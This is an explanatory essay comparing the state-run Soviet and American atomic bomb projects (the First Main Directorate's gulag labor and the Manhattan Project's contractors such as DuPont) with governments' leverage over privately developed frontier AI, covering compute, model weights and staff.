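# State-monopoly bomb projects and AI capability held by private firms

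## What did a bomb project need, and what does frontier AI need?

In the 1940s the United States and the Soviet Union each built an atomic bomb through a state organization with public money and priority access to labor and materials. Private companies, by contrast, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, sell access to them, and run them largely on chips owned by a handful of big technology firms. The US and Chinese governments both want influence over those companies, and the bomb projects are an obvious precedent for a government that wants a lot of it. How far the precedent applies depends partly on the physical facts of what goes into a bomb and an AI model.

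### The two bomb projects

The American project became an industrial undertaking in 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, President Franklin Roosevelt approved production of a bomb that January, and in August the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to develop and build it. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who headed the District, chose its three main sites in under four months: Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate uranium, Los Alamos in New Mexico to design the weapon, and Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium. The first test came on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the District's work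 on 1 January 1947.

From 1943, the physicist Igor Kurchatov led a small Soviet bomb project at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. After the bombing of Hiroshima, it became a national priority. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Under that committee, it set up the First Main Directorate to run the laboratories and plants. Kurchatov's team started a research reactor in Moscow in late 1946, and a much larger production reactor started in the Urals in mid-1948. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

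### What a bomb takes

A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. The bombs of the 1940s used two such materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which reacts chemically in the same way, so a separation plant has to sort the two by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons. A chemical plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium.

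Both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb begin at a mine and require heavy industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes the uranium route. Mined uranium is processed into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235, modestly for power stations or steeply for weapons. The Manhattan Engineer District built plants for three separation methods at Oak Ridge and pursued plutonium at Hanford. Groves's engineers froze the plant designs before the scientists had finished the underlying research. According to Atomic Archive, this led to repeated shutdowns and repairs once the machinery started.

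The third requirement is a weapon design. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. The second was hard to design, but designs are easy to pass on, and Soviet agents had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb by the end of the war. The description saved Soviet physicists a great deal of work, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to test a copy. Much of that time probably went into making plutonium, since the plant in the Urals produced its first plutonium metal in mid-1949 and the test followed within months. Sastry and colleagues cite historical studies of later cases in which access to design information was often not enough for a country to get the bomb.

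### What a frontier model takes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that handle many kinds of task. The term applies to different systems over time, as each new generation of models replaces the previous one at the frontier.

Developers train such a model by feeding it an enormous collection of text, images and other material, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it makes fewer mistakes. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A second stage refines the result with less computing and more human labor. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

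Compute, or computing power, is the largest expense. The chips sit in warehouse-like buildings called data centers. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the biggest site as New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon owns the site and the AI developer Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI records the same split between owner and user at many of the large sites. Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own data centers on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet in the same group.

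Research staff cost far less than compute. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 costs at about $9.7 billion, with about $6.8 billion going to compute and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Two Chinese developers that published accounts before listing their shares had much smaller budgets but a similar pattern of spending. Minimax spent about 57 percent on compute and 15 percent on staff, while Z.ai spent about 62 percent on compute and 23 percent on staff. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, roughly as much as the whole company cost to run in 2025.

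Payroll is a poor measure of how much the staff matter, though. Unlike chips, which work the same for any owner, researchers can resign if they dislike a new one. The last input, data, is the least like anything in a bomb project. Much of it comes from the public internet, and the work is in collecting, filtering and cleaning it.

Training an AI model produces a set of weights, in effect a very large computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

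### Chips, uranium and weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It reasons that chips are physical and very hard to make, and that the correlation between a model's test scores and the compute behind it is above 95 percent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disagrees. It argues that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and that technical knowledge can spread without limit, while a nuclear program depends on finite raw materials found in few places.

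The first camp has a good case on the supply of chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues point out that the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But chips are not radioactive, so the border detectors that catch uranium miss them.

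But chips are more like the enrichment plant than the uranium, as Sastry and colleagues themselves point out. A chip processes data, much as a centrifuge (a spinning machine that enriches uranium) processes uranium. A government that controls the chips can therefore decide who trains the next big model. It has much less control over models that already exist because a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied easily.

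Fissile material is scarce, and a state that uses it in a bomb or loses it to theft has less left. An AI model's weights can be copied without removing the original. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main limits of the nuclear comparison, because no physical constraint stops someone with access to the weights from making and sharing more copies. Some developers publish their weights, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall every copy afterwards. They knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

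Someone who stole a model's weights would still need hardware to run it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, which is why Sastry and colleagues see the release of weights as a serious threat to any control scheme based on chips. Running it for millions of people takes far more. Epoch AI attributes about $2.7 billion of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill to serving users. Stolen weights would give a small group the model's abilities right away, but a country that wanted to use them across its economy would also need data centers.

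Model weights and chips also become outdated quickly. Plutonium-239, the isotope used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas the largest AI data center had computing capacity equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and about 760,000 by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best ones anyone can download. If a government seized a leading model and let the research lapse, freely downloadable models could be at least as good about a year later.

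In 1945 fissile material had almost no civilian buyers, so taking it out of private hands put hardly anyone out of business. According to the Department of Energy, the United States did not break ground on its first reactor solely for exploring peaceful uses until August 1947. The power stations that came later mostly run on uranium far below weapons grade. Frontier AI has civilian customers from the start, and according to AI Frontiers, its developers need wide use to make a profit. The same weights can draft contracts for a law firm and sort intelligence reports for an army. There is no separate military grade to restrict, and a government that barred civilian customers would lose the income that helps pay for the chips.

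### Four things a state can hold

"Control" of a technology can mean several different things, and a government may have one of them without the others.

A government can own the inputs. The American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford because it had paid to build them. When someone else already owns the plants, the equivalent step is nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state.

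The Soviet state could order people to work on its bomb project. On 20 August 1945, a State Defense Committee decree relieved Boris Vannikov of his post as People's Commissar of Munitions and put him in charge of the First Main Directorate, which ran the project. An engineer at an American AI company can quit, regardless of who owns the facilities.

A state can hold a legal monopoly, so that nobody else may make or own a technology. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the US government a monopoly on producing fissile material in the United States. A company with the money and skill to build a plutonium reactor would have had no right to own it.

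The fourth requirement is the knowledge needed to run the work, which is the easiest to overlook because owning a factory doesn't provide it. The Manhattan Engineer District owned its plants but contracted outsiders to operate them, including the University of California, DuPont and Union Carbide, as *The Atomic Energy Commission* recounts. In AI, this knowledge sits mainly with the developers' staff. Civil-military fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and defense industry so that each serves the other, is partly an attempt to draw on such knowledge while leaving the companies in private hands.

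Even Beria's Special Committee was short of information. A historical account from the Wilson Center describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited, and it could requisition nearly anything it wanted within the Soviet Union. But the last point of the decree that created it ordered Beria to organize spying abroad to get fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

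## How did the Soviet First Main Directorate get its people, plants and materials?

Decree number 9887, which created the Special Committee, has thirteen points. The last orders espionage, and most of the others deal with a problem of planned economies. The Soviet state already owned the country's factories, laboratories and mines, so Beria had no private owners to buy out. But each site belonged to a ministry, and a minister who lost a factory still had targets to meet.

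### What decree 9887 allowed

The State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, filled the nine seats on the Special Committee mostly with men who already controlled what the project would need. Shamberg (2001) lists their posts in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Beria headed the NKVD, the security police, which also ran the prison camps. Georgy Malenkov managed the Communist Party apparatus, Nikolai Voznesensky chaired the state planning agency, Gosplan, and Mikhail Pervukhin was a deputy head of the government. Vannikov had worked in the arms industry. Avraamy Zavenyagin was Beria's deputy at the NKVD, and the Special Committee's secretary, V. A. Makhnev, was an NKVD general. The only scientists were the physicists Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The army's high command had no seat, whereas in the United States the army ran the whole project. Scientists held eight of the eleven places on a Technical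 Council, which examined research plans and designs before the Special Committee saw them.

The committee could issue directives that other government agencies had to carry out. If a matter needed a formal government decision, the committee took its proposal directly to Stalin.

The committee also decided how much money, how many workers and what materials the First Main Directorate needed, and Gosplan then entered those amounts in the plan under "Special Expenditures" of the State Defense Committee. Gosplan had to open a department just for this work. The department's head, Nikolai Borisov, was also a deputy director of the First Main Directorate, so the same official asked for supplies and planned their delivery.

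The State Bank financed construction, and the committee had its own account there. The decree also exempted the Directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities, who would normally have known how many people it employed.

No organization or individual could interfere in the Directorate's work or demand information about it without special permission from the State Defense Committee. The rule also covered work that other ministries did for the Directorate.

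Finally, the Special Committee had ten days to tell Stalin which institutes, design offices and factories it wanted to take over.

*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), a later order, shows these powers in use. It organized the work of KB-11, the bomb design bureau at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. The order referred to the bomb as a "jet engine". It assigned named engineers in several ministries a component and a deadline each, and required monthly progress reports to the Special Committee. The NKVD's successor, the Ministry of Internal Affairs, could start building without approved plans or cost estimates and charge whatever it spent. Workers sent to the site got 75 to 100 percent on top of their salary, and its scientists and managers got three meals a day when the country was short of food. The civil air fleet had to supply three aircraft, and the textile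 ministry a thousand meters of silk.

Vannikov himself was one of the ministers who received orders. He had lost the munitions commissariat in August 1945, but in March 1946 he became minister of agricultural machine building, a ministry that inherited many of the old munitions plants. When the resolution moved Plant No. 550 at Sarov from that ministry to the First Main Directorate, Vannikov headed both organizations.

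The design work still ran behind schedule. The resolution called for a plutonium bomb to be ready for ground testing by 1 January 1948. In February 1948, according to Shamberg, the government admitted that unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties had delayed the main components, and moved the date to 1 March 1949. The test took place almost six months after the new date.

### Old institutions and new plants

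Shamberg writes that the Soviet Union had to start making bomb fuel and building the bomb from scratch. That is a fair description of the plants, since no Soviet factory had ever produced plutonium or enriched uranium. The reactor, chemical works and enrichment plant were all new.

The First Main Directorate was built largely from existing Soviet organizations. The munitions commissariat transferred a factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, which went on to make uranium metal, and a Leningrad design institute that later designed the plutonium extraction plant. The NKVD handed over its uranium mines and Research Institute No. 9, where chemists and metallurgists worked out how to make plutonium metal. Vannikov's deputies came from the planning agency, the NKVD and the chemical industry. Senior officials from metallurgy, non-ferrous metals and the NKVD's construction arm joined them later.

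Other institutions stayed where they were and took assignments. In September 1945 the Special Committee approved a list of 20 more, including the Leningrad institute where Kurchatov had trained in nuclear research under Abram Ioffe. Leningrad's Radium Institute was assigned to find an industrial way to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The Moscow Electrode Plant replaced all its equipment to make graphite pure enough for a reactor.

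Soviet officials had gained plenty of practice during the war in organizing production across many agencies. By 1943, according to Shamberg, 1,300 enterprises under 60 commissariats and departments were making munitions. The First Main Directorate used the same methods, and many of the same people, to build the atomic bomb.

The First Main Directorate also used German specialists and skilled workers. About 300 were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948, many of them at two institutes near Sukhumi on the Black Sea. They worked mainly on uranium, and the Soviet authorities kept them away from weapon design.

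### The uranium chain

Uranium was the project's worst shortage. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, writes that Kurchatov asked for 200 tonnes of pure metal, 50 for a research reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. He began with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. In November 1942 the State Defense Committee had ordered mining to start in Tajikistan, but the mines had no roads or housing, and volunteers would not go. Donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the uranium work remained "completely unsatisfactory".

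About 500 people worked in the entire Soviet uranium industry at the end of 1944, by Medvedev's count. Shamberg's figure of 565 for April 1945, which includes construction workers, is consistent with that.

On 8 December 1944 Stalin transferred responsibility for uranium from the metals commissariat to the NKVD. The NKVD sent deported Crimean Tatars to the mines, along with prisoners it had picked from other camps for their experience in mining, geology or chemistry. By August 1945 Combine No. 6, the new mining and processing enterprise in Central Asia, had 2,295 prisoners at work. The uranium mines therefore used forced labor before decree 9887, and the First Main Directorate inherited it when it took over the combine that October.

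By 1950 the combine had 18,000 workers, of whom 7,210 (40 percent) were prisoners. Not all of the others were free. Medvedev counts several thousand deported Crimean Tatars and Moldavians among them. The Moldavians knew too much, so the authorities illegally stopped them from going home.

Output rose quickly, but the Soviet Union got far more uranium from the countries it dominated in Eastern Europe. The table uses Shamberg's figures.

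| Year | Ore at Combine No. 6 (tons) | Uranium from Combine No. 6 (tons) | Uranium in Eastern European ore (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 176,600 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 251,400 | 135.7 | 446.9 |
| 1949 | 407,500 | 200.3 | 978.5 |
| 1950 | 588,400 | 258.1 | 1,623.2 |

The last two columns are not quite comparable, because some of the metal in the imported ore would have been lost in processing. But those losses are unlikely to explain a three- to sixfold difference.

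Medvedev's account differs from Shamberg's in two places. Medvedev says imports stopped being decisive in 1950, but Shamberg's figures show them higher that year than in any year before. Medvedev also gives 1947 output as 66 tonnes of concentrate, yielding about 25 tonnes of metal, whereas Shamberg gives 66 tons of uranium contained in concentrate. Both cite the same Russian history of the mines, so one of them has probably misread it. Shamberg's account looks safer because it gives an unbroken series of annual figures.

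The sources agree about where the most important uranium for the first bomb came from. In 1945 a team under Zavenyagin found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which supplied the metal for Kurchatov's research reactor in Moscow. According to Medvedev, the first load of the production reactor in the Urals was mostly captured German uranium and metal from mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany. German prisoners of war and interned German civilians did most of the work in those mines. The gulag in Central Asia produced a minority of the uranium, and other forced labor produced much of the rest.

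### Prison labor at the plants

The plutonium complex in the Urals, Chelyabinsk-40, needed a reactor, a chemical plant, a metal plant and a town. Medvedev writes that the first 10,000 prisoners arrived in July 1946 and that the camp held 20,376 by the end of 1947. In 1948, prisoners and military construction troops together numbered about 45,000.

Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, also reports more than 20,000 prisoners there in late 1947. He puts the number at Sarov at about 10,000, while Medvedev puts it at more than 10,000. The two sets of figures may come from the same camp records, so their agreement is reassuring but not an independent check. Shamberg says that prisoners made up most of the builders at Chelyabinsk-40, while Medvedev's numbers suggest a little under half.

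The distinction between prisoners and soldiers may have mattered little in practice. Many of the soldiers had survived German captivity, and the Soviet authorities would not let them go home. One recalled that conditions in his battalion differed little from those in the labor camps.

Bukharin reports that at least 15 of the 114 camps in the gulag, the Soviet prison camp system, supported nuclear construction. Those 15 held about 100,000 of the system's 2.7 million prisoners in 1950, or roughly 4 percent. He also reports that running the finished plants took tens of thousands of workers and engineers. The project's total workforce is hard to give because it depends on whether one counts miners in Eastern Europe and workers at ordinary factories who filled one order for the Directorate.

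The cost in money is even harder to state, and no Soviet figure is as solid as Groves's $2.2 billion. The government set the prices, the builders at Sarov charged for whatever they spent, and much of the labor came from camps. Individual sums survive, such as 30 million rubles for the first round of building at Sarov, but they are little help in estimating the total.

To protect secrecy, the security police avoided assigning prisoners with less than three years left to serve to the project, according to Bukharin. After their sentences ended, many prisoners were exiled to the far north-east because they knew where the plants were. By January 1952, more than 10,000 people from the secret sites were living there under guard, on three-year contracts, according to the camp archives that Medvedev cites. As an inducement, prisoners at the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals who beat the daily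 quota by a wide enough margin could have that day counted as three days of their sentence.

In January 1949 the production reactor failed, and the project used prisoners to help save its scarce uranium. The aluminium tubes around the uranium had corroded and were leaking water into the graphite. The safe repair was to drop the uranium blocks through the bottom of the reactor into a pool, but that would have damaged many of them, and the project did not have enough fresh uranium for another load. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the uranium. Over 39 days, workers pulled out about 39,000 highly radioactive blocks from above and sorted them by hand. Thousands of prisoners took part, according to the plant's chief engineer. Kurchatov also went into the reactor hall and sorted some blocks, and Medvedev thinks the radiation shortened his life. Medvedev's belief that the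 accident had more victims than Chernobyl is a guess, because prisoners had no radiation meters and no records of their doses exist.

### Could a scientist refuse?

Kapitsa had more standing to object than almost anyone. He had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge for thirteen years, until the Soviet government stopped him from returning there in 1934. He ran his own institute in Moscow, headed the state agency for oxygen production, and was used to writing to Stalin.

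Kapitsa wrote twice about the bomb project. On 3 October 1945 he complained that Beria was rude to scientists and asked to give up his own administrative duties. On 25 November he wrote again at length, comparing Beria to a conductor who held the baton but could not read the score. He granted that Beria was energetic and quick to see what mattered, but proposed that no administrator's order should take effect until a scientist had signed it. He also objected to Kurchatov's pursuit of several kinds of reactor and several ways of separating uranium at once, because he thought a poor country should choose one route and put everything into it. He wanted to leave if his proposals were not accepted.

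Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December 1945. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost his institute and the oxygen agency. The official reason was that his oxygen machines did not work well enough, the verdict of a commission that included engineers he regarded as rivals. He was never arrested. He did small experiments at his country house and got his institute back in 1955, after Stalin and Beria had died.

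Kapitsa complained in his letters that he felt responsible for the bomb project but had no power to do things his way. In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, the historian Kozhevnikov (1991) does not read this as the complaint of a conscientious objector. He suspects that Kapitsa wanted to run the project himself and that his offers to resign were mainly rhetoric. People in the West, however, believed that Kapitsa had refused to work on the bomb, as The New York Review of Books notes.

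Kapitsa's letters support Kozhevnikov, since they are full of advice on how to get the bomb faster. So the episode is a weak test of moral refusal, but it does show what a scientist could lose by leaving. Kapitsa, a world-famous physicist who could write to Stalin, kept his freedom but lost his laboratory. Shamberg remarks that very few people who clashed with Beria were so lucky, and an engineer without Kapitsa's fame could hardly have counted on the same treatment.

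Those who stayed had reasons besides fear. Shamberg lists scientific curiosity, privilege and a belief that the country needed the bomb to balance American power. After the 1949 test, the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, received a million rubles, a car, two furnished houses and free travel for his family. The government also gave leading participants the right to educate their children at any Soviet institution. Shamberg, who had friends with a certificate granting this right, says that Jewish scientists had asked for it. Universities were already free, but in those years Jewish applicants found it nearly impossible to get into the good ones.

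### What explains 1949?

Historians mostly agree on the causes but disagree about which mattered most. Medvedev says the gulag played the main role in the project's speed. Shamberg says the scientists contributed most, with help from state priority, the arms industry, fear and espionage.

From 1943 Kurchatov had good physicists, and by that July he had studied 237 intelligence reports from the United States. But he had almost no uranium, and his colleagues later described the project's resources up to 1945 as insignificant. Besides skill and stolen information, the project needed a government willing to pay for mines and factories. The NKVD's takeover of mining in December 1944 helped somewhat, but the large expansion came after August 1945, when Stalin put the bomb ahead of everything else.

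The stolen American design probably did more to ensure that the bomb would work than to bring the test forward. Publications that Shamberg cites estimate that it saved about a year. But the designers had solved their problems by January 1949, and the plutonium parts were not ready until August, so an extra year of design work might have delayed the test by only about five months. Intelligence on reactors and enrichment also helped, but its effect on the schedule is harder to estimate.

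Medvedev's case is strongest for mining and construction. Camps put tens of thousands of people on empty sites within months, when free workers would not even go to the mines. However, threats did much less to solve technical problems. When the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals could not produce highly enriched uranium, Beria visited and told the engineers to fix the problem within three months or get ready for prison. He then brought in leading chemists, who proposed changes to the equipment, and the plant improved. It could still enrich uranium only to 75 percent, and the bomb needed 94 percent, so a different plant had to finish the enrichment using a giant magnet.

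Pressure from the top also made the work more dangerous. Physics Today, reporting on a conference of veterans and historians at Dubna, describes project milestones set for Stalin's birthday or another date from Soviet history, regardless of when it would be safe to go ahead. Holloway, in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, draws on a book by Arkady Kruglov, a veteran of the project, in reporting that haste damaged the environment and workers' health. Kruglov assumes the haste was necessary, but Medvedev argues that a Soviet Union which could have managed without the gulag would not have needed the bomb so quickly.

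On balance, priority explains the timing best. Coercion was one of the main ways the state turned that priority into mines and buildings, so the two are hard to separate. Neither would have worked without the physicists. Both historians' lists leave out the Red Army's occupation of Eastern Europe, although their own figures clearly show what an advantage it was. The Soviet Union did not have enough uranium of its own in time, so it took the rest from countries it had just conquered.

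### 1953 and the custody of the bombs

The system depended heavily on Beria. Stalin died in March 1953, and on 26 June, immediately after Beria's arrest, the party leadership abolished the Special Committee. The First Main Directorate became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately bland name for the ministry that ran the nuclear industry. Bukharin writes that purges then reduced the number of security police in its management and that it began to resemble the other arms ministries. The ministry kept the plants, the closed cities and most of the secrecy.

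KB-11's workshops built the first production models of the bomb in 1950, but according to Shamberg the armed forces did not receive them. The staff took them apart and stored them at KB-11.

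## How much of the Manhattan Project did private companies run?

Private companies designed, built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's plants, although the US government owned them and Army officers gave the orders. Universities ran much of the research, including the weapon laboratory at Los Alamos. Officials came to call this arrangement "government-owned, contractor-operated". Under it, the government pays for everything and keeps the output, while a company employs the staff and manages the work.

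### The contractors

At first the Army wanted one firm to do nearly all the engineering, and in June 1942 it picked Stone and Webster. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, that by October the parts of the work were too far apart and too technical for a single company. Groves therefore took the plutonium plants away from Stone and Webster. The scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, who were designing the reactors, had already rebelled against the firm because they thought its people lacked the experience.

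The largest plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, pumped a uranium gas through a porous metal barrier. Uranium-235 gets through slightly faster than uranium-238, but each pass barely separates the two, so the plant had about 3,000 stages. Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, designed K-25, and Union Carbide operated it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) puts its cost at $512 million, almost a quarter of the project's $2.2 billion. Builders had finished a third of the plant before Kellex had a barrier that worked. In late 1943 Kellex developed a better barrier than the one a factory in Illinois was already producing, and Groves let the company strip the factory and start again with the new one.

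Stone and Webster built Oak Ridge's other big uranium plant, Y-12, which used giant magnets, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the machines. The chemical company DuPont built a small reactor and a pilot plant for extracting plutonium at Oak Ridge, and the University of Chicago operated both. DuPont then designed, built and ran the whole plutonium works at Hanford.

Private companies also supplied the Manhattan Project's uranium ore, whereas Kurchatov's Soviet project had no such supplier. Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian mining company Union Minière, had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of very rich ore from the Congo to New York to keep it from the Germans. On 18 September 1942, the day after Groves took charge, his subordinate Kenneth Nichols visited Sengier and bought all of it, along with another 3,000 tonnes from the mine. A Union Carbide subsidiary bought American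 ore, and Mallinckrodt Chemical Works purified uranium.

The companies also made many of the technical decisions. According to Smyth, the Chicago laboratory proposed the essential parts of the Hanford process, answered DuPont's questions and reviewed its final designs, while DuPont did the engineering. DuPont set the design power of each Hanford reactor at 250,000 kilowatts, when the first Chicago reactor had operated at only 0.2 kilowatts. Smyth writes that in peacetime no engineer "in his right mind" would attempt such a jump in a single stage.

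Crawford Greenewalt, the chemical engineer whom DuPont sent to Chicago, was dismayed to find no operating manual and no flow sheet. His engineers finalized the design one part at a time so that work on the next part could begin. Some physicists hated this. Eugene Wigner, whose group had worked out the water-cooled reactor that DuPont adopted, thought the company had wasted months and was trying to monopolize a new industry. He threatened to resign. But DuPont's caution proved valuable. Greenewalt insisted on several hundred more fuel tubes than the Chicago physicists thought necessary. When the first reactor started in September 1944, xenon, a gas that forms as uranium splits, absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. Loading uranium into the extra tubes solved the problem.

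### What DuPont agreed to

DuPont did not want the job. It already had about as much war work as it could handle, it worried about explosions and radioactive fumes, and it remembered the public anger over its gunpowder profits from the First World War. *Corporate Partners* says it took a phone call from President Roosevelt to win over the company's president, Walter Carpenter, but the call may be a later embellishment. Smyth reports only that Groves told DuPont that Roosevelt considered the work vital. Carpenter himself recalled that Groves "laid it on the table", in an account that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also prints.

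Groves's memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, describes the board meeting. The directors found papers face down on the table and were asked not to look at them while Carpenter explained that the executive committee wanted to accept a government contract. The company took on Hanford in December 1942 under a contract with several unusual terms.

The government repaid all of DuPont's costs, including an allowance for a share of its head-office expenses, and DuPont had to return any of the allowance it did not spend. DuPont could keep its employees on company pay, which was about one and a half to two and a half times what the government or a university paid for similar work. Its managers could therefore move to Hanford without losing salary, rank or benefits. The government could hardly have recruited them otherwise.

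DuPont received its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, another extract from the memoir, Groves explains that Carpenter wanted no fee and that the dollar was included for purely legal reasons. Working without profit protected DuPont from a second round of profiteering charges and made its other demands easier for the government to accept.

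The most important of those demands was protection against loss. The title of that extract refers to workers who painted watch dials with radium during the First World War, many of whom fell ill years later. Groves and DuPont feared that plutonium might also cause illness years after exposure. The government took full responsibility for the unusual hazards and set up a fund, controlled by DuPont, to pay claims, so an accident could not bankrupt the company. Roosevelt initialed a letter approving the arrangement.

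The government also took possession of everything the plant produced, including the radioactive waste, which it still has. Staggers notes in *The Managers* that the Department of Energy manages Hanford today and contractors do the cleanup.

DuPont gave up all patent rights, which was its best answer to people who shared Wigner's suspicion. This also meant that no company could stop the government from giving the designs to someone else. General Electric later used DuPont's blueprints to build two more reactors at Hanford.

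Finally, DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended. According to Atomic Archive, the company also vowed to stay out of the bomb business altogether. The clause limited DuPont's time on a dangerous job that earned it nothing. Groves knew how unusual the contract was and had to persuade the government's comptroller general to accept it, but he thought it worthwhile because it brought in a single large firm that could do the work.

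### DuPont leaves

In September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender, DuPont asked the Army to find a replacement for it. Groves appealed to national defense, as he had in 1942, and praised the company's experience. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, warned that its departure would be a serious loss to the country. This time Carpenter did not give way, agreeing only to stay until the end of October 1946 if necessary, because Congress was slow to set up a permanent atomic agency.

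Groves thought Monsanto, which already ran the laboratories at Oak Ridge, was too small to take over Hanford as well. He preferred General Electric, but its president, Charles Wilson, hesitated for months. Wilson wanted to return the company to peacetime production and worried about liability, and nobody knew what the new atomic law would require. He accepted on 28 May 1946, with a clause that let General Electric drop the contract if it judged the law's conditions unacceptable. The government covered the company's costs and liabilities, as it had for DuPont, and agreed to pay for a laboratory where General Electric could develop nuclear power.

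DuPont had left Hanford by September 1946, and the handover went smoothly. The government owned the reactors and the designs, and many of the engineers and technicians stayed on under a new employer. So the government kept much of the practical knowledge when it lost DuPont's management.

The project lost its urgency after the war. Radiation had swollen the graphite blocks inside the reactors, which were bending the fuel tubes, so in March 1946 the Army shut down one of the three reactors to preserve it and reduced the power of the others. A year later David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the country had no atomic weapon ready for use.

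The Commission complained that General Electric was building houses and waste tanks instead of reactors. The company replied that in peacetime it had to persuade suppliers to provide steel and cement, and that the wartime maker of pure graphite had closed its graphite plant. The Commission sent a shipyard executive, Carleton Shugg, to Hanford to speed up the work, and within seven months more than 10,000 construction workers were on the site. General Electric's researchers also found that running the reactors hotter let displaced carbon atoms return to their places, which stopped the graphite from swelling. The United States had 13 weapons at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

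### Could a company refuse?

In 1942 the president could already place compulsory orders with manufacturers and seize the plants of those that refused, under a law from 1940. But seizing DuPont would have given Groves factories that made nylon and explosives, when he needed engineers to design a kind of plant that nobody had ever built. A seizure order was a poor way to get their best work. DuPont therefore had a strong bargaining position before it signed, and used it to demand protection from losses and a way to leave the project.

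Companies could refuse more easily in peacetime. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, records that DuPont left in 1946 and that Monsanto withdrew from the Oak Ridge laboratories in 1947 (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972). But in 1950 *Time* reported that DuPont had agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb for another dollar, on the same terms as at Hanford. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, told stockholders that the company had not wanted the work and had accepted only after the highest levels of government assured it that the work was vital.

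The government was then suing DuPont in three antitrust cases. Time magazine gives the suits as a reason for DuPont's reluctance, since growing larger would make the company more of a target. The suits could also have made it awkward to refuse the government, though there is no sign that this decided the matter. DuPont's two acceptances have more in common with each other than with its exit in 1946. Both times, the country was at war (fighting in Korea had begun in June 1950) and the request had the president's authority behind it.

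### How Groves got what he needed

Groves had to get his supplies from private firms, without a central planner like Gosplan to allocate them. Most of the firms' other customers were also working for the war. The War Production Board rated orders by priority, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. Two days after his appointment, Groves got the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, to let the Manhattan Engineer District use the top rating, AAA, whenever it needed to. The District could then put its orders ahead of others at almost any factory in the country without owning it.

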